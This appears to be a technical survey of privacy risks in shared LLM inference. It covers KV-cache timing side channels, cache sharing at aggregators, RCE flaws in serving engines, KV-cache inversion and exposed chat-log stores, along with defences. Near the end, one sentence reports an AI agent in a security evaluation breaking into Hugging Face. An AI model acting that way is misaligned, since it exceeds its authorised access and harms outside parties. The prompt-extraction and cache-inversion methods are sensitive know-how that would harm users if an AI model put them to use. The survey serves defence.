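In September 2026, Abu Bakar measured how artificial traffic affected the difference in response times between cached and uncached prompts on a vLLM server with real users. The server ran a model with 8 billion weights on one processor. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* reports the difference in average response times divided by their typical variation. This ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two programs began sending continuous requests, with no statistically detectable further drop at four or eight programs.

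A larger experiment measured how often a cached prompt was faster than an uncached one, where 50% is chance. With only the server's ordinary traffic, the cached prompt was faster 65% of the time. This fell to 53% when artificial requests overlapped with about 61% of a probe's duration, then rose to 57% when the overlap was almost complete. Abu Bakar suggests that intermittent traffic may disturb the comparison more than steady traffic, because two successive probes can run under very different conditions. The drop also appeared when vLLM ran across two machines. Two smaller tests with SGLang were inconclusive, partly because that server was already sharing its processor with other work.

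An attacker can try to overcome noise by repeating the measurement. Abu Bakar calculates that a majority vote over nine pairs of measurements would be right 90% of the time under ordinary traffic, 56% at the worst point and 70% at saturation. The calculation assumes that the nine results are independent, which is hard to achieve in a real attack. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the attacker's first probe puts the guessed text into the cache, so a fast response to the second may be due to the first probe rather than another customer's prompt.

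To get another clean measurement, the attacker must wait for the entry to expire or push it out with other requests, and the victim's text must then return to the cache. On their small test server, Song and colleagues cleared the cache in about five seconds with 15 unrelated requests. The attacker can easily bring back a system prompt by starting a new conversation with the application, which then sends the prompt again. A private document that someone sends once does not come back, so the attacker may have only one good chance to test each guess.

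The objection is therefore strong when an attacker wants to recover unknown private text from a large service. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect a single additional cached token on commercial services and did not achieve a practical extraction attack. The objection is much weaker when an attacker wants to check whether another user has submitted a long, known document. Song and colleagues built a summarisation application on DeepSeek's commercial service and submitted documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens. They treated any response under two seconds as a sign that another user had already submitted the same document. This test had an accuracy of 89% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

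Abu Bakar also warns against relying on traffic as a defence. Traffic falls at night, and an attacker can choose when to measure. Traffic also does not affect the cached-token counts that many providers report.

### Audits of commercial services

Outsiders can use response times to test whether two of their own accounts share a provider's cache. Gu and colleagues did this with 17 providers in September and early October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters so that nobody else could have sent the same text. One account sent a prompt, and the other sent one with the same first 95% but a different ending. The researchers collected 250 response times this way and 250 for entirely new prompts, then compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures how far apart two distributions are and calculates how likely a gap at least that large would be if both came from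 the same source. The team reported caching only if that probability was below one in 100 million, with a stricter limit when it ran several tests on the same service.

Tests detected caching at eight providers, and seven of these shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache was for a model that converts text into embeddings. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's Claude shared caches only within an organization, as both companies' documentation stated. Each test cost no more than $8.44, and at most of the services one request from one account was enough to detectably affect another account's response times.

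The audit could miss caches. DeepSeek's response times showed no significant difference, although its reported token counts confirmed that it was caching prompts. The other providers where the audit found no caching may therefore still have used it. DeepSeek's token counts also indicated that it kept users' caches separate.

The researchers informed the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publication. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service. The audit also revealed that the embedding model processes each token without using later ones, a design detail OpenAI had not published. The service reused work for prompts with the same beginning and different endings, which is possible only with this design. Keeping customers' caches separate would not have hidden the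 design, because a customer can run the test with a single account.

### Where the cache boundary lies today

OpenAI separates prompt caches by organization, while Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision that a customer can create within an organization. Sun and colleagues, who report these rules from the providers' documentation, add that Claude's caches are separated only by organization when customers use the model through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Google's own Gemini models offer automatic caching, which Google manages, and explicit cache objects, which customers create, reuse and delete.

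Isolating each organization protects companies from one another, but it doesn't protect a company's users from each other. The summarisation application that Song and colleagues built sent every user's documents through one DeepSeek account, as many applications do, so the provider saw the attacker and the victim as the same customer. Similarly, if a company's directors and junior staff share an organization, an employee could test whether someone has submitted a particular merger agreement.

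The same difficulty affects aggregators, services that take requests through one interface and pass them on to several inference providers. An aggregator may have thousands of customers but send all their requests with its own API key. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested the aggregator OpenRouter with OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. Two accounts shared a cache when they used OpenRouter's default keys, but not when they contacted the providers directly. Through OpenRouter, Groq reported cached tokens for the second account in every test that returned a count, and OpenAI did so in 4.8% of tests. Fireworks showed a clear difference in response times. The sharing disappeared when each customer gave OpenRouter a separate provider key.

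Fahey told OpenRouter about the problem in November 2025, but Sun and colleagues still found it in their 2026 study. Their basic test takes four requests. If Ana and Ben are two customers of an aggregator, it works like this:

1. Ana sends a long random text. The provider should report no cached tokens.
2. Ben sends the same text. Any cached tokens must come from Ana's request.
3. Ana sends the text again, to check that the cache is working.
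4. Ben sends a different random text, which should again produce no cached tokens.

The researchers tested model listings that covered 80.5% of eligible traffic on OpenRouter, measured in tokens. Accounts could read each other's cache entries through 12 of 28 listings, and those 12 carried 33.7% of the traffic. They also examined five open-source programs that companies use to run similar services. None assigned customers separate provider keys by default, and all five allowed the leak with both OpenAI and Anthropic when customers shared a key.

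On one commercial route, the team also recovered eight consecutive pieces of a planted text without access to the account that had sent it. The text contained 16 bits of information, equivalent to eight choices among four options. A real document contains far more, but the result shows that step-by-step recovery can work outside a laboratory when the service reports precise token counts. Coarser counts, changing routes or a limited budget can each stop such an attack, though the researchers do not regard these obstacles as security measures.

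An aggregator cannot solve the problem by creating more API keys, because keys within the same OpenAI organization share a cache. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organization, so an aggregator with more than 100 customers in one organization has to put some of them in the same workspace. OpenAI lets callers attach a "prompt cache key" to a request, but according to Fahey this only influences which machine receives the request. Two customers with different cache keys may still reach the same machine and share its cache.

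### Defences and what they cost

The most reliable defence is to give each customer a separate cache. The provider must then process a shared prompt opening once for each customer who uses it. Gu and colleagues expected the loss of efficiency to be small because unrelated users seldom send the same long text. The slowdowns that Chu and colleagues measured show that it depends on the model and the traffic. The loss could be large for programming tools that send thousands of tokens of standard instructions.

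The cache salt in vLLM keeps customers apart without separate storage, but the operator has to choose it carefully. If the salt were a public account number and callers could set it themselves, an attacker could enter the victim's number. Addagada's design, KVGov, calculates the salt from the customer's verified identity and a secret on the server, using HMAC, a standard method for producing a hash that nobody can reproduce without the secret. This adds one calculation per request. Addagada evaluated the defence only in simulation, but separating cache keys this way relies on well-understood cryptography. Errors are more likely in the surrounding software, which must attach the right salt to every request, including retries and requests redirected to another provider.

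Addagada proposes leaving a prompt's public opening unsalted and adding the salt at the first block where customers' texts may differ. Because the hashes are chained, everything from that block on stays private. For a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, the estimated time to first token is 41.2 milliseconds, compared with 32.8 with a fully shared cache and 149.6 with an empty one. The scheme would keep about 93% of the time saved by full sharing. With only 1,500 shared tokens, it would keep about 63%. vLLM's existing salt applies from the first block, so the proposal would require changing the engine.

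Sun and colleagues modelled a similar division with 5,713 recorded requests and found that it would increase costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. The division is safe only if the shared opening is public. A developer's confidential system prompt may look like a standard opening because it appears in thousands of requests, but leaving it unsalted would let outsiders test for it.

Chu and colleagues designed SafeKV to make this distinction automatically. The system treats every new block as private and checks it in the background so that the user does not have to wait. It first applies simple rules to find items such as email addresses and identity numbers. A small language model then checks for less obvious private information, and a larger one checks uncertain cases. If SafeKV classifies a block as harmless, other customers can reuse it. The system also monitors reuse and makes a block private again if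 an unusual pattern suggests that someone is probing it.

Compared with separate caches, SafeKV reduced the added delay by up to 40.58% and increased the number of requests the server could handle by up to 2.66 times. However, its classifier will sometimes be wrong. For example, it may miss a confidential business plan that contains no names or account numbers. The monitoring limits the damage from such errors, but an attacker who needs only one request to confirm a document may finish before the system reacts. Selective sharing therefore suits services with a lot of common, clearly harmless text better than those whose customers work with trade secrets.

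A provider could instead keep a shared cache and delay fast replies until they look like slow ones. The provider would still save computing time, but customers would lose most of the speed gain. Chu and colleagues argue that a small or random delay would not be enough, because response times for uncached prompts vary widely. An attacker who collects many measurements could still distinguish cached from uncached prompts unless the provider delayed fast responses until they took nearly as long as the slowest uncached ones. The provider would also have to stop reporting cached tokens and discounting them, since either would reveal that a prompt had been cached.

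A salt does not protect a semantic cache, which matches questions by meaning rather than by hash, so the operator has to limit each search to the current customer's stored questions.

### Eavesdroppers on the network

Separate caches don't protect against someone who can observe a customer's encrypted connection, for example through a shared Wi-Fi network or an internet provider. This eavesdropper needs no account and sends no prompts, but can see the size and timing of each packet. Many services send an answer token by token, and a packet's size can reveal the length of the token inside. Gu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Weiss and others partially reconstructed encrypted answers from these lengths. Other researchers used the delays between packets, which can vary with how easily the service predicts the next words. Microsoft's Whisper Leak, published in 2025, also concerns packet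 sizes and timing. These leaks can occur even if the customer has a dedicated machine. Providers can reduce them by adding random padding to packets or sending several tokens together at regular intervals, but padding increases the data sent and grouping tokens makes the display less fluid.

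## Serving software and the separation of customers on shared machines

Timing attacks infer prompts from outside a server, but an attacker who can run code inside the serving engine can read many tenants' prompts directly, because the engine holds them in readable form. Remote code execution flaws let an outsider run a program of their choice on a machine. Since 2024, security researchers have found such flaws in vLLM, SGLang and several other engines, and in November 2026 an attacker used one to break into the inference provider NEAR AI.

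### What each layer keeps apart

The operating system gives each running program, called a process, its own memory. If Ana's company and Ben's company each ran a separate copy of the engine, neither copy could read the other's prompts. In a shared engine, both companies' prompts are in the same process, and only the engine's bookkeeping separates them. An attacker who takes over that process can read all of the prompts in it, regardless of the protections around the process.

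If an attacker takes over the serving software, the container or virtual machine around it still limits how much further they can get. A container gives a process a private view of files, other processes and the network. It starts quickly and needs little extra memory, but all containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel, or in a privileged tool that sets up containers, may give a program control of the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. To escape, an attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the program that divides up the real hardware. The hypervisor usually offers fewer openings than a full kernel.

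*NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, warns that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and recommends adding at least one stronger layer, such as virtualisation. However, virtual machines take longer to start and usually reserve whole graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. Some NVIDIA GPUs can be divided into up to seven parts with separate memory, but these parts are too small for a model that takes up 140 gigabytes.

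Network rules determine which machines can connect to each other, so they can block outsiders from the numbered ports that an engine uses for internal traffic. They do not stop a malicious prompt or image, because it arrives in a request that the service has to let through. The GPU prevents a program from reading memory that currently belongs to another program, but it may leave a finished program's data in memory, where the next program could read it.

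### Messages that run as code

A large model often runs on several processors or machines, which constantly exchange work. To send an object such as a list of requests, a program converts it into a sequence of bytes (serialisation), and the receiver rebuilds the object (deserialisation). Many engine developers assumed that only their own machines could connect, so they left these channels without a password or any other check.

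Many of the channels also use pickle, Python's built-in format for converting objects to bytes. In a data-only format such as JSON, a message might record that a request belongs to Ana and has 2,000 tokens, and the receiver stores those facts. A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include function calls, and the receiver carries them out as it reads. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains this in its advice against the format. Whoever writes the bytes can therefore choose what the receiver does, and any code they include runs before the receiver can check the rebuilt object.

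In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack passed messages from an unprotected network port to Python's pickle module. They then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, all of which used the messaging library ZeroMQ. Developers had copied code from one project to another, and SGLang's vulnerable file began with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ (The Hacker News, 2025).

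The projects repaired the flaw in different ways. Meta switched to JSON in October 2024 (CVE-2024-50050), and Modular switched to msgpack, another data-only format, in June 2025 (CVE-2025-60455). vLLM's developers replaced the vulnerable engine core with a new default (CVE-2025-30165). NVIDIA kept pickle but added an HMAC check that relies on a secret shared by the machines (CVE-2025-23254). This blocks attackers who lack the secret, with little overhead, but an intruder on one machine in the cluster may find the secret there and use it to attack the others. When Oligo published its report, SGLang had only incomplete fixes and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve had none.

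Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, though it could link only some of them to production inference servers. The Hacker News lists two severity ratings for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. The most important question for an operator is whether outsiders can reach the port, which neither rating measures.

### SGLang and the break-in at NEAR AI

SGLang's developers kept pickle as the default for internal messages, and in 2026 researchers repeatedly found new ways to send data to pickle from the network. Antiproof, which found three of that year's flaws, traced one to an option that lets callers supply code that adjusts how the model chooses tokens. The option is off by default, but SGLang's documentation recommends it for serving DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.

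In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another unprotected port. Two weeks later, CERT/CC published six more flaws. One let attackers bypass a filter that SGLang's developers had added to make pickle safer. The filter used a denylist, a list of functions that a message may not call, which fails if it omits a single dangerous function. A list of permitted functions is safer, and a data-only format such as msgpack avoids the problem. The developers had begun moving to msgpack, but CERT/CC received no response from them about the July reports.

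In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) recorded a flaw in a debugging feature that had already appeared in the July list. The most serious of these flaws required no login, but each depended on how the operator had set up the server:

| Flaw | Affected SGLang versions | What exposes the server | Fix | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-3059, CVE-2026-3060 | Before 0.5.10 | Media generation or separate encoding machines, with an open port | 0.5.10 | CERT/CC |
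| CVE-2026-7301 | 0.5.5 and later | Media generation, with an open port | None at publication | Antiproof |
| CVE-2026-7304 | 0.4.1.post7 and later | The option for callers' own code | None at publication | Antiproof |
| CVE-2026-14890 | Not stated | A backup system for models split across machines | None on 16 July | CERT/CC |
| CVE-2026-15969 | Not stated | An open address for loading model add-ons | None on 30 July | CERT/CC |
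| CVE-2026-111391 | 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 | The debugging server | None listed | OffSeq |

Two other flaws in the July list leaked assets without running any code. If the operator had set an administrator's key but no ordinary API key, one address returned API keys to anyone who requested it. If the operator had set no keys at all, an attacker could make the server send out the model's weights.

On 8 November 2026 an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of NEAR AI's inference servers. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have read requests while the server was processing them, including those in the company's confidential mode. That mode uses a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area meant to shut out even the machine's owner, but SGLang was running inside it.

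The attacker then moved on to other systems and downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users of a discontinued chat product, along with plan and balance information for some of them. The attacker also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents, and two customers' API keys had been visible in logs. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened stored conversations in the chat product.

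NEAR AI revoked the exposed keys, replaced its other credentials and installed a fix on all its inference servers. But as The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) pointed out, the company had not named the CVE or the affected versions, or said whether SGLang's developers had released a fix, so other operators could not tell from what it disclosed whether their own servers had the same flaw.

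An inference server has to receive requests, load weights and return answers. An operator can block most other connections and keep account databases and administrators' passwords out of the server's reach. These restrictions would not have protected the requests on the compromised server, but they might have protected the accounts and agents. The drawback is mainly extra maintenance, because engineers have to list every connection the server needs and update the list when the software changes.

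### Ray clusters open to the internet

Ray is an open-source program that distributes Python work across many machines, and some operators use it to run a model that is too large for one machine. Anyone who can connect to its job service can submit a program, and Ray will run it without requiring a login. Security databases list this as CVE-2023-48022. Ray's developers dispute the entry because they designed Ray to run submitted programs on closed networks. There is no corrected version, so operators have to isolate the cluster themselves.

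Oligo saw a few thousand Ray servers on the internet when it first reported attacks in March 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports more than 230,000 by November 2025. That count includes decoys that researchers had set up to observe attackers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or already compromised. The attackers mainly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, but they also searched for cloud passwords and used Ray's own scheduling functions to spread from machine to machine. They kept remote access to one cluster open for 22 hours.

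A closed network may not be enough to protect Ray. A later flaw, CVE-2025-62593, allowed a malicious web page to send commands to Ray through the browser of a developer running it on the same computer. Ray 2.52.0 fixes the flaw. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported in August 2026 that attackers were using the flaw and gave federal agencies three days to fix it.

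### Attacks inside an ordinary request

Some attacks use the same interface as legitimate prompts, so closing internal ports does not stop them. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of small flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which runs many kinds of models. Triton's processes exchange data through shared memory, which several programs can read and write. An oversized request could trigger an error message containing the name of a private memory region. Triton also let clients name a region for their own inputs and outputs, which saves copying, but it did not check whether that region belonged to them.

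An attacker could therefore enter the private area's name and read or change the server's internal data. The attacker could then take over the server without logging in, though Wiz withheld the details of this last step. NVIDIA fixed the three chained vulnerabilities (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) in version 25.07, released in August 2025.

vLLM had a similar problem with error messages. Operating systems place a program's data at random memory addresses so that attackers do not know where to aim. When a client sent vLLM an invalid image, the error message revealed one of these addresses. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US national vulnerability database, this reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight. Combined with a second flaw in a library that decodes images and video, it could lead to remote code execution.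 The problem affects versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. GitLab lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10 but notes that only servers running a video model are affected.

A request can also make a server fetch data that the user should not have access to. SGLang accepts image URLs in prompts, and before July 2026 researchers found that it did not restrict them (CVE-2026-15974). A user could direct the server to a file on its own disk or to an internal service that outsiders cannot reach. An operator can reduce such risks by fetching and decoding images in a separate process that has no access to internal services or other tenants' prompts. Copying the result to the engine takes extra time, but usually little compared with running the model.

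### When customers bring their own model

Some providers also run models that customers upload. A model file can contain code, either because it is a pickle or because a new type of model needs its own program. A customer who uploads such a file can run code on the provider's machine without exploiting a flaw in the engine.

In early 2024, Wiz tested three such services. At Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running models, the researchers uploaded a model in pickle format and asked the service to run it. The code in the file ran in a container that could contact an internal cloud service that issues credentials to machines. With the machine's credentials, the researchers gained further rights in the cluster and could have reached other customers' models. Hugging Face fixed the isolation flaws and began continuously checking its cloud configuration. It continued to accept pickle files,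 which many researchers still used, but scanned them for suspicious content and promoted safetensors, a format that stores only the model's numbers.

Replicate let customers upload complete containers. Researchers at the security company Wiz uploaded one that shared its network connection with another container, which was already logged in to a Redis store that managed many customers' requests. By inserting commands into that connection, the researchers could have read prompts and changed where results went. Replicate blocked this attack, encrypted its internal traffic and restricted what model containers could do on the network.

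On SAP AI Core, a training job could run under the same user ID as the network filter meant to restrict it, so the filter let its traffic through. Wiz then found internal storage and an administration service that required no password, and gained control of the cluster. SAP made an initial fix in February 2024, but Wiz bypassed it within two weeks. SAP completed the fixes in May.

All three services had to run customers' code, so the danger came from what that code could reach. Code that escapes its container onto the host machine can reach even more. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which many cloud services use to connect containers to GPUs, had two serious flaws that allowed such escapes. NVIDIA fixed the first, CVE-2024-0132, in version 1.16.2 and closed a remaining gap in version 1.17.4.

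The second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, affected versions up to 1.17.7. When a container started, the toolkit ran a helper program with full rights on the host machine, which took settings from the container's own files. A customer could use those settings to make the helper load the customer's code and gain control of the host and everything on it. Wiz needed only a three-line build file to start the attack. Version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw, and operators who could not update immediately could switch off the helper.

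A customer who can only send prompts to a provider's own models cannot use this flaw, because the attack requires starting a crafted container. Wiz reports that, a few months earlier, similar escapes had given it access to sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, two services that accept customers' containers.

Operators who download models from public sites face the same danger. vLLM has a setting that is supposed to prevent it from running code supplied with a model, but several flaws bypassed this protection or a similar check:

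- CVE-2026-22807 affected versions from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026012220* (2026) traces it to Python modules that a model's configuration tells vLLM to load at start-up.
- CVE-2026-4944 affected two model families, NemotronVL and KimiK25. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*, vLLM's code for these models always allowed outside code, regardless of the operator's choice.
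- CVE-2026-41523 affected versions before 0.22.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) attributes it to a check written as an assertion, a kind of test that Python skips when it runs in optimised mode.

An operator who relied on the setting alone was therefore unprotected. Datasets can be as dangerous as models. In July 2026, an AI agent from an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face through its dataset-loading software, according to tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face's Incident Report, Context Bombs, AI does Cryptanalysis*.

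The safest arrangement is to run each customer's models in a separate virtual machine with no cloud credentials and no access to the provider's internal network, but this gives up the savings of shared machines. Providers can reduce the cost by accepting only safetensors files for model types that their own software already supports. Customers with new kinds of models then have to wait for support or pay for a separate machine.

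### Data left in GPU memory

In January 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), a flaw in some GPUs that did not clear a small, fast working memory between programs. In the firm's test, a model with 7 billion weights ran on an AMD GPU while a second program on the same GPU repeatedly read the leftover data, about 181 megabytes for each question to the model. Because the model was public, the researchers could repeat its last calculation on the recovered numbers and work out which tokens it had produced, reconstructing its answers with few errors.

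The LeftoverLocals flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination but did not appear in tests on NVIDIA GPUs. An attacker had to run a program on the victim's GPU, which a customer with only API access cannot do, so the flaw mattered more for phones, personal computers and services that rent out shared GPUs than for most hosted models. The manufacturers released or announced fixes, though not immediately for every older device.

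A provider can erase a GPU's main memory before assigning it to another customer. An NVIDIA A100 with 80 gigabytes can write about two terabytes a second, so this takes about 0.04 seconds, which is negligible when a machine is reassigned once an hour. Shared engines constantly reuse memory from one request for another, so they typically skip this step and let new data overwrite the old. This is safe only if the engine never reads past the part it has just written.

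### From a stored KV cache back to text

The KV cache is much larger than the text it represents. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, and in each layer it stores eight keys and eight values per token, each with 128 numbers of two bytes. The total is

80 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

The KV cache for 10,000 tokens takes up about 3.3 gigabytes, compared with roughly 40 kilobytes for the same tokens as text. Since GPU memory is scarce, operators move older caches to ordinary memory, disks or other machines. vLLM's security guide warns that traffic between its machines, including KV cache transfers, is insecure by default.

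An attacker who copies a cache and has the model's weights can recover the text. The first layer is the easiest place to start because many open models compute a token's values there from the token alone, before combining it with the surrounding text. The attacker can calculate these values for every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama 3, and look up each stored item in the resulting table.

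In deeper layers, the values also depend on earlier tokens, so the attacker has to recover the tokens in order, starting with the first. After recovering the first ten, for example, the attacker tries possible eleventh tokens and compares the results with the stored values. This resembles guessing a prompt from response times, but the comparison is far more precise, and the attacker can repeat it on a private computer without the provider noticing.

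*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates both approaches and a third, which loads a stolen cache into the model and adds an instruction to repeat the earlier text. Keeping the weights secret makes all these attacks harder for someone who has only stolen a disk. It helps less against an intruder on the server, who may also have access to the weights.

Encryption protects caches on disks and in transit. If one processor core can decrypt three gigabytes a second, ten cores could decrypt the lease's cache in about a tenth of a second. Processing the lease again would take about 4.5 seconds at the rate Song and colleagues estimated for a model of similar size, so reusing the cache would still save most of the time. Luo and colleagues propose KV-Cloak, which reversibly scrambles the cached numbers and adds little delay. Neither method protects prompts from an attacker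 who controls the running engine.

The software that stores the caches also needs protection. LMCache, an open-source program, can run as a separate server that shares KV caches between several engines. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported in October that this server passed unauthenticated messages to pickle (CVE-2026-105192). Oligo had warned about the same combination nearly a year earlier. By default, only programs on the same machine can connect to the server, but an example configuration from its developers opens the port to other machines. In the official containers, the server runs with full administrator rights.

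The flaw was present from version 0.3.9, and no fix existed when the security firm JFrog disclosed it. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), published nine days later, lists only versions before 0.5.6 as affected, which suggests that 0.5.6 contains the fix. Separate reports, all from a single account, allege that outsiders could read different tenants' cached data without logging in. LMCache's developers had not confirmed these reports when The Hacker News published its article.

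A cache salt would not prevent that kind of access, because a program that can read the whole store does not need a matching request. Operators therefore have to require a login for the cache server and limit which machines can connect to it, even if every tenant has a different salt.

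## Open databases, chat logs and how long they are kept

A log store often holds the text of users' chats, along with their account numbers and access keys. Someone who copies it can read that text directly, whereas someone who copies a KV cache still has to turn numbers back into text. Several operators have left such log stores open to the internet.

### Why logs hold so much conversation

Logs are records that programs write as they run so engineers can later find out why something failed or ran slowly. The easiest way to log a request is to record all of it, including the prompt and the session token or API key sent with it.

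Logs can hold many more copies of a conversation than the main database does. Suppose Ana pastes in a lease and asks ten questions about it, one at a time. The database stores the lease once. But the software sends the whole conversation to the model with each question, so a log of complete requests contains the lease ten times. If the request router and the serving engine each keep such a log, there are 20 copies. When Ana deletes the chat, the service removes the database entry, but the copies in the logs remain until they expire, unless an engineer has written a program to find and delete them.

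Logs also tend to get less protection than customer databases, which usually sit behind a program that decides who may see which record. Many programs need to write to a log store, and engineers need to search all of it, so limiting each reader to a few records would defeat the store's purpose. Teams may also set one up in a hurry, to investigate a fault or try out a new system, without thinking of it as a store of customer data.

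### DeepSeek's open log database

After DeepSeek's R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, researchers at Wiz checked how well the company had protected its systems. They listed about 30 internet addresses under DeepSeek's domain, most of which belonged to harmless things such as the chatbot's web page and the API documentation. They also looked beyond the two ports that websites normally use and found two others open. Both led to a ClickHouse database that required no password. The search took minutes. ClickHouse is an open-source program for searching large amounts of data quickly, and companies often use it for logs. One of the database's two addresses began with "dev", a common label for development systems.

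ClickHouse includes a web page where visitors can run queries. The researchers asked for a list of tables and found one with more than a million log lines, the earliest from 6 January 2025. The lines contained chat history and API keys in plain text, along with the names of internal services and details of how DeepSeek organised its files. The number of conversations can't be worked out from the number of lines, because one request can produce many lines and some lines contain no chat. Wiz did not say how many users the logs covered, or whether the keys belonged to customers or to DeepSeek's own services.

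Anyone who found the database had full control of it and could read, change or delete records. Depending on its settings, ClickHouse can also read files from the server's disk, which might have revealed passwords and given access to other DeepSeek systems. Wiz saw the exposed chats but did not test this file access, because its researchers limited themselves to finding out what the database contained. The danger to other systems is therefore inferred from how ClickHouse works.

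DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz did not establish how long it had been open or whether anyone else had copied the data. The date of the first log entry doesn't show how long the database was open, because older entries may have been deleted automatically. Wiz found the database within minutes, and others could have found it just as quickly. To find out whether anyone else had accessed it, DeepSeek would need connection records from outside the database, since an intruder with full control could have deleted the ones inside it.

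Such a database can stay open for months. In 2025, researchers found 116 gigabytes of logs in an unprotected store belonging to Vyro AI, whose apps include the image generator ImagineArt. According to *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* in Today's General Counsel, search engines had indexed the store as early as February. It held only a few days of logs at a time, but these included login tokens as well as prompts. A thief could have used a token to take over an account and read its older chats. Deleting logs quickly therefore gives limited protection if the remaining logs contain working credentials.

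### 302.ai's open file storage

The aggregator 302.ai gives customers access to models such as ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai had left 17.6 million files in publicly accessible storage on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the files totalled 22.72 terabytes, including nearly 9 terabytes of images, 7.7 of video and 5.6 of audio. More than 144,000 of the files, or less than 1%, were chat logs.

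Each chat log contained the user's prompts and the model's answers, with the model's name, the time and the number of tokens used. Some included dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, which users had probably typed in themselves. More than 26,000 ZIP archives held other conversations and the files users had attached to them. Several logs came from the customer support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer. People who wrote to that chatbot had no particular reason to know that 302.ai existed or that it kept their messages.

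DeepSeek's database let visitors run commands, which made it more dangerous to the operator's other systems than 302.ai's storage, where visitors could download complete files. The 302.ai files may have been worse for the people in the conversations, because they included attachments and did not have to be pieced together from log lines. Cybernews could not determine why 302.ai's storage was open but considered an accident likely. Cloud storage usually has a setting that makes files readable without a login, which services use to show images on web pages. If an operator keeps chat logs in the same place as the images, that setting exposes both.

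302.ai took the files offline after Cybernews contacted the company. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had downloaded anything, but outsiders normally cannot see who has accessed a company's storage. The exposure did not involve a breach at any model provider, but 302.ai could still have had its own copy of a prompt even if the provider had deleted it immediately.

### When a logged-in user can read someone else's record

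A service can require a password and still show one user's chats to another. Checking who a user is (authentication) and checking what that user may see (authorisation) are separate steps, and programmers sometimes leave out the second.

Sandeep Hodkasia, the founder of the security testing firm AppSecure, found such a flaw in Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. When a user edited an earlier prompt to get new text or a new image, Meta's servers gave the edited prompt and its answer a number. Hodkasia watched the traffic from his own browser, changed the number and received another user's prompt and answer. TechCrunch's *Meta fixes bug that could leak users’ AI prompts and generated content* (2025) reports that he told Meta on 26 December 2024 and that Meta fixed the flaw on 24 January 2025, paid him $10,000 and found no evidence of abuse. Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone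 to see private conversations* (2025) distinguishes this flaw, which could expose private chats, from an earlier controversy over Meta AI's public feed, where users had shared chats without realising that strangers could see them.

As an example with invented numbers, Ana, user 101, edits a prompt, and the server stores it as record 7001. Ben, user 202, is logged in to his own account and requests record 7001. A faulty server looks up record 7001 and sends it. A correct server looks for a record 7001 that belongs to user 202, finds none and returns an error. The faulty server retrieves the record it requested but should not have requested it for Ben, whereas in the ChatGPT incident of 2023 the server requested the right record and received the wrong one. Checking that the record belongs to the user prevents both leaks.

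The comparison takes almost no computing time, but programmers have to include it in every function that fetches a record. Long random identifiers help, because Ben cannot guess them as he could guess 7002 after seeing 7001. The check is still needed, because identifiers also end up in shared links, screenshots and logs.

A missing ownership check is harder to find than a missing password. An operator can scan its own addresses for open databases in minutes, but to find a missing ownership check, a tester has to use one account to try identifiers belonging to another, and repeat this for each function. The faulty responses look like ordinary traffic, although an account that requests thousands of consecutive records should attract attention.

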